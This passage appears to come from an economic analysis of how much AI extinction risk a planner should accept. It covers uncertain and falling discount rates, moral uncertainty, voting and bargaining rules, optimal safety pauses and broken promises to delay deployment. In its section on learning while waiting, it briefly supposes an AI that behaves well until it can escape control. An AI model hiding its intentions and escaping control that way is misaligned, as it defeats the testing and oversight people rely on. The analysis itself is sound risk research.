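Many people seem to think more is at stake than Jones's sum includes. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, which Jones's sum omits. But the median American in the study said extinction would need a 30 percent chance of happening this century before preventing it should be society's top priority. Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed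 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) and found that they did not generally regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to recover.

Government spending suggests even less concern. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved. By her calculation, the matching benchmark in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) is ten times higher. The public may misjudge tiny probabilities, and each country can leave the cost to others, so she does not conclude that extinction matters less than the sum of the deaths.

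None of this shows how bad extinction would be, since people can neglect a danger that they ought to take seriously. A planner who believes that it involves a further loss, K, can add that loss to the calculation. The cutoff becomes

δ* = [U(with) - U(without)] / [U(with) + K].

If the further loss is as large as all the welfare in a successful future, every cutoff halves, so Jones's 4.9 percent becomes 2.4 percent and his 29 percent becomes 14.5 percent. As long as K stays in the same proportion to welfare, changing ρ still moves the cutoffs in the same direction as before.

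Growiec and Prettner suggest a different correction, in which any extra weight society puts on extinction adds to the discount rate, ρ. But in their results, at a curvature of 2, a planner with a higher ρ accepts more immediate risk, so putting more weight on extinction would lead the planner to accept more risk. A separate loss such as K avoids that mistake.

The comparison between extinction and ordinary deaths also depends on what happens to the population afterwards. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that the usual case for giving extinction priority, that it would destroy all future generations, assumes the population would recover from ordinary deaths. In Jones's model, the death of a tenth of humanity makes every later generation a tenth smaller, so it is as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction. If the population instead recovered, closing the gap by 2 percent a year, the deaths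 would be less bad than that chance of extinction. With constant wellbeing and a ρ of 0.5 percent, the loss from the deaths would equal 4 years of humanity's present welfare, compared with an expected loss of 20 years from the 10 percent chance of extinction.

This weakens the case for accepting AI risk in exchange for fewer cancer deaths, which is central to Jones's most permissive results. A cure saves people who are alive now, but if the population would settle at the same size with or without it, the cure adds few people to the distant future. Extinction would still prevent everyone in that future from existing. A patient planner should then accept a risk much lower than 91 percent, and might accept even less as ρ falls.

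### When a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk

| What AI brings | Curvature γ | Effect of a lower ρ on the risk accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in consumption, with no growth before or after | Any | None | The gain is the same share of welfare every year |
| Infinite consumption at once | 2 | Lowers it, from 7.1% to 3.1% in Jones's example | Ordinary growth would have brought later people close to the ceiling anyway |
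| 10% growth forever | 1 | Raises it, from 36% at a ρ of 2% to 62% at 0.5% | People with AI keep pulling further ahead |
| 10% growth forever | 1.25 | Raises it until ρ is about 1.5%, then lowers it | The advantage grows for some decades and then fades |
| 10% growth forever | 2 | Lowers it, from 4.9% at a ρ of 2% to 2.2% at 0.5% | The advantage fades within a century or two |
| A few years of fast growth, then ordinary growth | 1 | Lowers it, from 14% at a ρ of 4% to nothing at 1% | The gain is fixed, while the lives at risk keep improving |
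| Infinite consumption and half the deaths, with births unchanged | 2 | Raises it, from 30% to 91% in Jones's example | The population with AI keeps growing relative to the population without it |
| Fast growth, then certain extinction | 1 to 2 | Makes the planner insist on a later date | The benefits come first and the loss comes last |
| Fast growth with a hazard that never ends | 1 to 2 | Lowers the yearly hazard accepted | More of the years in which the hazard could strike now count |

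## What happens to the acceptable risk when the discount rate is uncertain?

All these cutoffs assume that the planner knows the utility discount rate, ρ. Jones tries two values, and Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try several, but always one at a time. A real planner has to decide without knowing which value is right, since the experts in Drupp's survey gave answers from 0 to 8 percent. The results below extend Jones's formulas to show how much risk such a planner should accept. Only the single-rate cutoffs appear in his papers.

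### Averaging over the possible rates

Suppose the planner gives probability p₁ to the rate ρ₁, p₂ to ρ₂, and so on. Let U₁(with) be the total welfare of a successful AI future at the rate ρ₁, and U₁(without) the total without AI. Adopting AI has the higher expected welfare if

p₁U₁(without) + p₂U₂(without) + … < (1 - δ) × [p₁U₁(with) + p₂U₂(with) + …].

Write δ₁* for the cutoff of a planner who is certain of ρ₁, so that U₁(without) equals (1 - δ₁*) × U₁(with). Substituting this for every rate gives the cutoff for the uncertain planner:

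δ* = w₁δ₁* + w₂δ₂* + …,

where w₁ = p₁U₁(with) / [p₁U₁(with) + p₂U₂(with) + …], and likewise for the other weights.

When the discount rate is uncertain, the highest acceptable risk is a weighted average of the highest acceptable risks at each possible rate. Each rate's weight is proportional to its probability times the welfare that a successful AI future would have at that rate. Low rates make any long future worth more, so they get more weight than their probability alone would give.

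In this example, AI brings infinite consumption immediately and does not change death rates. Utility curvature is 2, a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, and ordinary growth is 2 percent. The effective discount rate D, which is ρ minus population growth, is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent.

| Effective rate | Welfare if AI succeeds | Part of it gained from AI | Cutoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
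| 1% | 700 | 33.3 | 4.8% | 83% |
| 5% | 140 | 14.3 | 10.2% | 17% |
| 1% or 5%, equal odds | 420 | 23.8 | 5.7% | |
| 3%, the mean rate | 233 | 20.0 | 8.6% | |

If the risk of AI catastrophe were 7 percent, a planner who used the mean discount rate would accept it, but one who accounted for uncertainty in the rate would not.

A wider spread of rates has a larger effect. If the effective rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 percent, the cutoff is 0.9 percent, compared with 8.0 percent at the mean rate. The lower rate has 98 percent of the weight, so the cutoff is close to the 0.7 percent that a planner certain of that rate would accept. Even if the lower rate had only a one in ten chance of being right, the cutoff would be 2.1 percent, compared with 9.9 percent at the mean rate.

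### The same answer from a falling discount rate

The planner could instead follow Weitzman's method: average the discount factors for each year, then use the averaged factor to add up wellbeing. This gives exactly the same cutoff. In symbols,

p₁ ∫ e^(-ρ₁t) × N_t × u(c_t) dt + p₂ ∫ e^(-ρ₂t) × N_t × u(c_t) dt = ∫ [p₁e^(-ρ₁t) + p₂e^(-ρ₂t)] × N_t × u(c_t) dt.

Both sides add up the same quantities in a different order.

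The averaged factor implies a falling schedule of rates, and no constant rate can replace it for every purpose. In the example, a constant rate of 1.7 percent gives the same value for the successful future, and a constant 2.2 percent gives the same value for the part of it gained from AI. But the constant rate that gives the same cutoff of 5.7 percent is 1.3 percent, which is lower than both. AI's advantage comes mostly in the early decades, before ordinary growth has made everyone rich, when the forward rate is still high. Extinction would also take away the later centuries, which the schedule discounts at lower rates.

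### When patience makes the planner bolder

Uncertainty about the discount rate can also raise the acceptable risk. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, as in Jones's most permissive example, and that ρ minus the birth rate is equally likely to be -0.45 percent or 1 percent. Jones's cutoff, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe, is 91 percent at the lower rate and 30 percent at the higher one. For a planner who doesn't know which rate is correct, the cutoff is 89 percent, because the successful future is worth 30 times as much at the lower rate. At the mean of the two rates, the cutoff would be 43 percent.

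Uncertainty about the discount rate therefore moves the acceptable risk towards the level the patient planner would accept. The next table compares several cases, using effective rates in every row except the last, where the rates are ρ minus the birth rate.

| What AI brings | Curvature | Possible rates | Patient planner | Impatient planner | Mean rate | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
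| Infinite consumption | 2 | 1% or 5% | 4.8% | 10.2% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Infinite consumption | 2 | 0.1% or 5% | 0.7% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% growth | 1.25 | 1% or 5% | 17% | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| 10% growth | 1 | 1% or 5% | 50% | 20% | 29% | 47% |
| Infinite consumption and half the deaths | 2 | -0.45% or 1% | 91% | 30% | 43% | 89% |

At a curvature of 1.25, the uncertainty hardly matters here because the patient and impatient planners accept nearly the same risk. If the lower rate were 0.1 percent, they would disagree, and the uncertain planner would accept only a 5 percent risk, compared with 17 percent at the mean rate.

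Uncertainty about the discount rate has the same effect in the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, although that model uses a very different valuation of life. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate equally likely to be 0.2 or 5 percent, the planner accepts an 88 percent risk of immediate extinction at a curvature of 1, compared with 49 percent at the mean rate. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner accepts a 0.09 percent risk, compared with 0.28 percent at the mean rate.

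### British rates in the AI model

A planner who wants an official value for ρ can use only two parts of HM Treasury's old 3.5 percent discount rate, pure time preference and the allowance for catastrophic risk, because only these could apply to wellbeing. The table shows the cutoff when AI brings infinite consumption, the curvature is 2 and the population is stable, so that the effective rate is the sum of the parts.

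| Parts of the British rate included | Effective rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Allowance for catastrophic risk | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Both | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Both, plus the allowance for growth | 3.5% | 9.1% |

The 6.1 percent cutoff is probably too high because, as the 2026 British review found, the allowance for catastrophic risk combines the danger of extinction with lesser risks, such as a project becoming obsolete. An obsolete project doesn't reduce the number of people alive to enjoy their lives. If the planner replaced the allowance with Stern's 0.1 percent for extinction, the effective rate would fall to 0.6 percent and the cutoff to 3.3 percent.

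The closest thing to an official falling rate for wellbeing is the schedule that HM Treasury used for health. It started at 1.5 percent, fell to 1.286 percent after 30 years and reached 1.071 percent after 75. If the last rate continued forever, the cutoff would be 5.3 percent. If the planner ignored everything after year 125, as British appraisals do, the cutoff would be 6.9 percent. It is higher because ignoring those later years removes a quarter of the value of the future but only 2 percent of what AI adds to it.

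The 9.1 percent in the last row of the table counts growth twice, because the welfare formula already includes it through u(c_t).

The official schedule for consumption would also be wrong because it falls largely due to uncertain growth, which affects the AI decision differently from an uncertain ρ. Suppose the effective rate is known to be 1 percent, but ordinary growth will be either 1 or 3 percent forever. The cutoff rises from 4.8 to 5.4 percent, because AI's riches are worth more if people would otherwise stay poor for longer. A planner who replaced ρ with a falling consumption rate would mistakenly treat this uncertainty about growth as a reason to accept less risk.

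### What if some experts choose zero?

Zero was the most common answer on ρ in Drupp's survey, and it has an extreme effect on the average. Suppose the population is stable, nothing else threatens humanity, and AI would bring infinite consumption. If ρ is zero and the curvature is 2, extinction would destroy an infinite amount of welfare. The welfare gain from AI is finite, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same utility ceiling. Any probability that ρ is zero, however small, therefore reduces the acceptable risk to zero.

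Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers does not solve the planner's problem. The gamma distribution fitted earlier to the survey's mean and standard deviation gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, but it gives so much to rates close to zero that the value of the future is still infinite and the cutoff is still zero.

The risk of extinction from dangers other than AI makes the total finite. The next table includes this risk as a yearly background hazard and is based on the assumption that ρ is either zero or 1 percent.

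| Chance that ρ is zero | No background hazard | Hazard of 0.01% a year | Hazard of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0 | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 38% | 0 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The last row uses the share of surveyed experts who chose 0.1 percent or less. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, the cutoff is 1.8 percent under the whole gamma distribution, compared with 5.4 percent at the experts' mean ρ and 3.3 percent at their median.

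The assumed hazard matters as much as the experts' opinions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the risk of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. If people eliminated every other danger, a 1 percent chance that ρ is zero would lower the cutoff from 4.8 percent to about 0.05 percent.

AI's effect on the population matters even more. A planner with a ρ of zero and no background hazard judges AI almost entirely by its effects in the very long run. The cutoff is therefore zero if the population stays the same, 50 percent if longer lives double it once, and close to 100 percent if AI makes it grow faster forever. For a planner who is uncertain about ρ, a small probability that it is zero can lead to any of these cutoffs, depending on a population forecast that nobody can make with confidence.

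### Does ignorance justify averaging?

Averaging is easy to defend when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as the background hazard, because the average of the possible survival chances is the overall chance of survival. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about population growth.

Pure time preference is different, since no observation would reveal how much a later generation's wellbeing ought to count. A planner who is unsure about this faces moral uncertainty. One proposal is to treat it like uncertainty about facts: score each option under each moral view, weight each score by the probability that the view is correct, and add them up. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and it is what the averaging does when the rates represent rival moral views.

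*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* limits the rule to cases where people can compare amounts of value across theories, because otherwise the expected value is undefined. Arrow's panel of economists also thought that disagreement about values should be treated differently from uncertainty about facts, but did not propose how.

### Putting rival views on one scale

Someone who discounts wellbeing at 5 percent believes that a year of life counts for about 5 percent less if it comes a year later. That belief concerns only the ratio between one year and the next, so it doesn't determine whether a present life matters as much as a patient person thinks, or five times as much.

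The cutoff of 5.7 percent is based on the assumption that the patient and impatient views agree about the value of wellbeing today. A planner could just as consistently assume that they agree about the value of wellbeing in 50 years and differ about every other time, which would raise the cutoff to 8.0 percent. If they agreed about the value of wellbeing in 100 years, the cutoff would be 9.7 percent. A later date gives more weight to the impatient view because its holders must then place an enormous value on present lives.

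This is the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle in another form. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the original puzzle by asking what an extra pound would be worth to people in each possible economy, but no similar measurement can compare rival moral views.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a similar problem about family in *Moral Uncertainty*. Sophie believes that her relatives matter more than strangers, then starts to doubt it. If everyone matters equally, strangers might matter as much as she thought her relatives did, or her relatives might matter only as much as she thought strangers did. MacAskill and his co-authors think that which is right depends on why she changed her mind. If she decided that it was arbitrary which people were her relatives, she should raise strangers to her relatives' level.

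A planner who comes to think that dates of birth are arbitrary would raise the weight she gives future people's wellbeing to match the weight she gives present people's. This supports using the value of wellbeing today as the common unit for both views, and so supports the 5.7 percent figure. But the argument depends on how the planner's doubts arose, and someone who was impartial from the start might have no reason to accept it.

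The planner could also give each view equal total weight by dividing its welfare totals by the value of a successful AI future on that view. Losing that future then counts equally on every view, and the cutoff is the average of 4.8 and 10.2 percent, or 7.5 percent. With discount rates of 0.1 and 5 percent, the same method gives a cutoff of 5.4 percent instead of 0.9 percent. In the example where AI also halves deaths, it gives 61 percent instead of 89 percent.

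Freeman and Groom describe an imaginary market between experts that leads to the same weights. If the experts all start with the same wealth, one with a discount rate of 5 percent has five times the influence of one with a rate of 1 percent. When wellbeing is constant, this exactly offsets the fivefold difference in how much they value the future.

Philosophers have argued about whether fairness between theories makes sense. Ted Lockhart proposed giving each theory the same distance between its best and worst options, by analogy with giving each voter one vote. Andrew Sepielli replied that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that equalising the extremes is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues agree that the method is flawed, because it ignores the options in between. They would instead equalise the variance of each theory's values, a measure of how widely the values are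 spread.

In the infinite-consumption example, the choice between these methods hardly matters if the planner applies the variance method to three certain outcomes (extinction, life without AI and successful AI), since the cutoff is again 7.5 percent. But if the only options are adopting AI and refusing it, equalising the variance makes the difference between them the same size under every view. The planner then chooses the option favoured by the more probable views, no matter how much is at stake.

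MacAskill and colleagues intend their variance method for theories with no common scale. Rival discount rates probably do have one, because patient and impatient people both measure human wellbeing and disagree only about how its weight changes with time. They may also agree about how much it matters to save someone's life this year. This makes the 5.7 percent easier to defend than the 7.5 percent, although choosing today as the common point is still an ethical judgement.

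### Should near-zero rates decide everything?

Even if the scales are right, many people will object that someone with a ρ near zero should not settle the question for everyone else. The corresponding objection to expected choiceworthiness is called fanaticism. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should lie, but gives a tiny probability to the view that lying is infinitely wrong. That probability times infinity is still infinite, so expected choiceworthiness forbids the lie.

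They reject the suggestion that Doug should give the absolutist view zero probability, because he can imagine evidence that would make him take it seriously. They add that the calculation breaks down once he gives some probability to the opposite view, that failing to save the ten would be infinitely wrong. Their main reply is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral views too.

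That reply fits discounting well. A very small chance that humanity faces almost no background danger can dominate the value of the future, just as a zero ρ can, and uncertainty about background danger is entirely factual. But showing that another field has the same problem does not solve it, and a planner still has to choose a number.

The comparison with Doug also exaggerates how eccentric the patient view is, since 38 percent of Drupp's experts chose a ρ of 0.1 percent or less. The question is whether those experts should have nearly all of the influence on the average because their view makes the stakes larger.

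Ruling out rates below zero would not be neutral either. *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* (2024) argues for a negative rate on the grounds that morally deserving people should have priority and that future people will probably be more deserving than we are. If the planner assigned a 1 percent chance to ρ being -0.2 percent forever, a background hazard of 0.1 percent would no longer keep the value of the future finite, and the cutoff in the infinite-consumption example would return to zero.

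Mintz-Woo objects that a zero rate would require too much of people alive now, because there could be so many future people that tiny benefits to them would outweigh large losses to us. He proposes a small positive rate to account for the chance of events that make today's decision irrelevant. This limits how far the patient view can dominate, but the table above shows that the limit is weak unless those events are fairly likely.

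Makins argues in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that the problem of comparing theories and the problem of one theory "swamping" the rest both arise from how the standard rules value an option. Those rules value it by how much one would desire it supposing a given theory were true. If he is right, choosing a better scale would not remove the underlying cause of these problems.

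### Voting, bargaining and other rules

A planner can avoid comparing amounts of value by having the experts vote. If AI brings infinite consumption and the curvature is 2, more patient experts have lower cutoffs, so a majority vote would adopt the median expert's cutoff. At the survey's median ρ of 0.5 percent, with a stable population and no background hazard, that cutoff is 2.9 percent. The experts with a ρ of zero and the one with a ρ of 8 percent would have no more influence than the others.

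With more than two options, the choice can depend on the voting rule used to combine the views. Suppose a planner gives 51 percent probability to an impatient view that ranks full adoption first, limited adoption second and no AI last, and 49 percent to a patient view that ranks limited adoption first, no AI second and full adoption last. A planner who follows the more probable view chooses full adoption. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. Under each view, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. These points are multiplied by the view's probability and added across views. Limited adoption, the compromise, wins with 1.49, against 1.02 for full adoption and 0.49 for no AI. However, the result can change when someone adds another option, and the rule ignores how much better one option is than another.

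Other philosophers would settle the matter by bargaining between imagined delegates, such as a patient one who discounts at 1 percent and an impatient one who discounts at 5 percent. Each delegate compares a proposal only with the default, which is what happens if the talks fail, so they need no common scale. If the default is no AI, the patient delegate will refuse any risk above 4.8 percent. If the default is that AI goes ahead, the impatient delegate will refuse to stop it unless the risk is above 10.2 percent. When the two have nothing else to trade, the default decides the outcome. They could do better by negotiating over several policies at once, with the patient delegate conceding on matters that affect only the near future.

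Economists have studied the same problem as one of combining people's preferences. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes three rules from Chambers and Echenique. The first adds up everyone's discount functions with fixed weights, which leads to the averaging used so far. The other two are pessimistic, with one using the least favourable weights and the other the least favourable discount function. This pessimism does not make the planner cautious about extinction, because every future in the example has positive welfare. The least favourable discount function is therefore the impatient one, and a planner who uses it accepts a risk of 10.2 percent.

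*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) points out that a geometric mean is a natural candidate for combining discount factors, because the factors for successive periods multiply rather than add. The geometric mean of e^(-0.01t) and e^(-0.05t) is e^(-0.03t), so this method justifies using the mean rate, 3 percent, and gives a cutoff of 8.6 percent. It also avoids the problem of scale, because the result does not depend on the year in which the two views agree. But using it for uncertain facts would be a mistake. If the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 19 percent, not the 5 percent that a geometric mean implies.

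Groups that combine different rates also have trouble keeping to a plan. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) discusses Jackson and Yariv's result that if people discount at different rates and the group respects their unanimous preferences, then either one person dictates the group's choices or the choices are inconsistent over time. A committee that averages its members' discount factors could therefore approve an AI policy and later want to reverse it without having learned anything new.

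Even the open-minded planners in Millner's *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), who agree about the long-run discount rate, could accept very different levels of risk. Suppose two planners both use a rate of 0.5 percent after year 100, but one uses 1 percent before then and the other uses 5 percent. If AI would bring infinite consumption, the planner who starts at 1 percent accepts a risk of up to 3.5 percent, and the one who starts at 5 percent accepts up to 9.6 percent. Their cutoffs differ because the rate each uses for the first century determines how much weight remains for all later centuries.

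The table applies the main rules to the infinite-consumption example, with equal odds on each rate.

| How the planner combines the rates | 1% or 5% | 0.1% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, with no AI as the default | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Average, if the views agree about wellbeing today | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Equal total weight for each view | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Geometric mean of the discount factors | 8.6% | 8.0% |
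| Average, if the views agree about wellbeing in 100 years | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Least favourable discount function | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Bargaining, with AI as the default | 10.2% | 10.2% |

All of these rules give cutoffs within the range set by the patient and impatient planners, so the choice of rule matters only when the estimated risk falls inside that range. In Grace's survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 16.2 percent. If all of that were a risk of extinction, it would be too high under every rule in the table. The researchers' median estimate was 5 percent, which, with discount rates of 1 or 5 percent, would be acceptable under every rule except bargaining with no AI as the default. If the lower rate were 0.1 percent, a 5 percent risk would also be too high under averaging from today, but still narrowly acceptable under equal total weight.

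## What do falling rates imply for delaying AI and paying for safety?

The cutoffs so far come from a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If safety research lowers the risk over time, a planner can also wait. Waiting postpones the benefits of AI, and an impatient planner loses a larger share of the future's value from that delay. But waiting also lowers the risk to everything that comes later, which a patient planner values more.

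Suppose population is stable and wellbeing is 6 units a year without AI and 7 with it. This would be the case, for example, if AI brought unlimited wealth, the economy didn't grow without it, and the curvature were 2. If the risk is 5 percent, another year without AI gives up an expected 0.95 × 7 - 6 = 0.65 units. A successful future is worth 7/ρ units, which is 140 at a utility rate ρ of 5 percent and 700 at 1 percent. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.46 percentage points when ρ is 5 percent, or by more than 0.09 points when ρ is 1 percent.

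If the risk keeps falling at a proportional rate k, the planner should launch when it reaches

δ(launch) = δ* × ρ / (ρ + k),

where δ* is the now-or-never cutoff, here 1 - 6/7, or 14.3 percent. The table assumes that the risk starts at 5 percent and that k is 10 percent a year.

| Utility discount rate | Risk at launch | Wait before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 6 months |
| 3% | 3.3% | 4 years |
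| 1% | 1.3% | 13 years |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 36 years |
| 1% or 5%, equal odds | 1.8% | 10 years |

In this example, the now-or-never cutoff is 14.3 percent at every discount rate ρ, so a planner who could not wait would launch at once regardless of the rate. If the planner can wait, ρ determines whether the wait lasts months or decades. Uncertainty about ρ lengthens the wait to 10 years, from the 4 years that the mean rate of 3 percent would justify.

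### Pauses in Jones's model

Tom Houlden extended Jones's model online to include ordinary growth and also used it to study pauses. He assumed that the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI and 30 percent with it, and that AI carries an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year. A six-month pause for safety research would lower the later hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

Houlden found that this pause raised welfare only if curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and some losses were around 0.4 percent.

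He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. He first found that many planners should not pause at all. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had accepted a choice that was better than its neighbours without checking more distant ones. With the corrected code, he found that pausing was worthwhile in more cases, so his original conclusion was too strong.

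A separate calculation used his assumptions, with a curvature of 2 and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year. The best pause was about 5 years when ρ was 4 percent, 14 years at 2 percent and 24 years at 1 percent. A six-month pause also produced a small gain, so the losses he reported at higher curvatures deserve some caution.

Removing ordinary growth changes the 5-year and 14-year pauses by less than a year. Delay is then worse, because people stay at today's living standards while they wait. But the planner would also run the AI for longer once it started, which makes a lower hazard more valuable.

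### Waiting when only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching AI far more capable than humans would be best for people alive today, giving no weight to later generations. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that successful AI would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 97 percent.

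Waiting makes the AI safer, but some people die before it arrives. If m₀ is the yearly death rate today and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, his assumptions imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ - m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + k).

A higher discount rate lowers this figure and so lengthens the wait, the opposite of its effect in the first table. The gain here is extra centuries of life, most of them far in the future, while a failed launch would take away the next few decades, which matter more to an impatient person.

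Bostrom notes that discounting can have the reverse effect if AI also makes life much better, because that benefit starts at launch and an impatient person wants it soon. The next table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Most of the figures are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the first and last in the right-hand column follow from the same assumptions.

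| Discount rate | Life after AI is no better, only longer | Life after AI is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Impatient people switch to wanting AI sooner when life after AI is better by a factor of 1 + (m₀ - m₁)/k. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, life would have to become 23 percent better. With progress of 1 percent a year, it would have to become 3.4 times as good.

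Bostrom also allows for people valuing an extra year less when they already expect a long life. With that adjustment, a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after AI, he gets these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | 4 days | 4.4 years | 46 years |
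| 10% | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little. The remaining risk can be large even after the best delay. For example, with progress of 10 percent a year, someone who starts at a 50 percent risk launches once the risk has fallen to 20.6 percent.

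Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, because they could then study the system itself. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and would carry a 50 percent risk if launched today, the best plan is to pause for about 16 months after building it. He advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

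In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier case for preventing extinction. Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse such a gamble, even for a life of a thousand years. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom says that he has left later generations for future work and that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

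Omitting later generations has a very large effect on the results. Suppose ρ is 0.5 percent, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and life after AI is twice as good. A planner who counts only people now alive, and values extra years equally, launches AI after 9 years, when the risk is 20 percent. If births would keep the population constant with or without AI, a planner who also counts later generations waits 29 years, until the risk is 2.3 percent.

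Lowering ρ to 0.1 percent reduces the first planner's figure only to 19 percent, but the second's to 0.5 percent. The first planner counts only people now alive, and has a reason to hurry even at a low discount rate because about 2.5 percent of them die each year. Falling rates therefore have little effect on Bostrom's results but a large effect on those of a planner who counts everyone.

### Learning while waiting

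Society can also learn more about a technology's dangers over time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast to adopt a technology while this learning continues. According to Jones's summary, they found that delaying adoption can be best if the harm would be irreversible.

Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and is otherwise safe, and testing would eventually show whether it is deadly. Wellbeing is again 6 without AI and 7 with it. The planner could launch today, because 5 percent is below the cutoff of 14.3 percent, but testing first would let the planner reject a deadly system and keep the 6 units. It is worth waiting up to 7.6 years for the test result if ρ is 5 percent, and up to 38 years if ρ is 1 percent. If the two rates are equally likely, the limit is 26 years, twice the limit at their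 mean rate.

Bostrom models less reliable tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. In the scenario where a capable system is five years away, the planner starts out unsure how dangerous it is. Testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years at slightly higher risk, because good results make the planner confident enough to proceed.

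The case for gradual adoption depends on limited use revealing the danger without causing the catastrophe. That is plausible for many kinds of misuse, but less so for an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to escape control.

### Why a planner might break its own promise

A long delay works only if later decision-makers stick to it, and a falling discount rate can give them a reason to abandon it. Suppose the rate is 5 percent for the next 30 years and 1 percent after that, and a government must choose between £100 million in year 30 and £130 million in year 40. The first is worth £22.3 million today and the second £26.2 million, so the government plans to wait for the larger sum.

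In year 30, its successors reconsider the choice. If they keep to the original schedule, the rate is now 1 percent, so the later sum is worth £118 million and they wait as planned. If they restart the schedule, the rate for the next ten years is 5 percent, so the later sum is worth only £79 million and they take the £100 million, even though they have learned nothing new and their circumstances are exactly as the first government expected.

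The same figures apply to a safety programme that costs £100 million in year 30 and brings £130 million in benefits ten years later. The government would approve the programme in advance but cancel it in year 30, when payment was due.

A promise to deploy AI only after more safety work can fail in the same way. Suppose a powerful AI will be ready in 30 years with a 3 percent risk of extinction, and ten more years of research would cut the risk to 1 percent. Wellbeing is 6 without AI and 7 with it, discounted on the same schedule. Under the original plan, the future valued in year 30 is worth 684 units if people wait and 679 if they deploy at once, so today's planner promises to wait. If the schedule restarts in year 30, waiting is worth 255 units and deploying at once is worth 257, so the later planner breaks the promise. That planner would wait only if the extra research could cut the risk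 below 0.04 percent.

British guidance counts years from the date of each appraisal, so its schedule of discount rates restarts with each new appraisal. France's Quinet commission set its rates by calendar date, with the change in 2070, so two French appraisals made ten years apart would use the same rate for 2080 unless the government revised the schedule. Britain's rates fall by much less than 4 points, so reversals are rarer but still possible.

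### Uncertainty that ends and disagreement that lasts

A falling discount rate need not cause reversals if it comes from uncertainty about a fact. Suppose the return on capital is either 1 or 5 percent, with equal odds, and everyone will learn which before year 30. Today, the expected present value of £130 million in year 40 is £52.4 million, and that of £100 million in year 30 is £48.2 million, so a government that had to decide now would choose to wait for the £130 million.

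If the return turns out to be 5 percent, later governments will take the £100 million. That changes the decision, but today's government would have wanted them to do it, because they have information it lacked. A plan to wait if the return is 1 percent and take the money early if it is 5 percent is worth £54.7 million, more than always waiting or always taking the money early.

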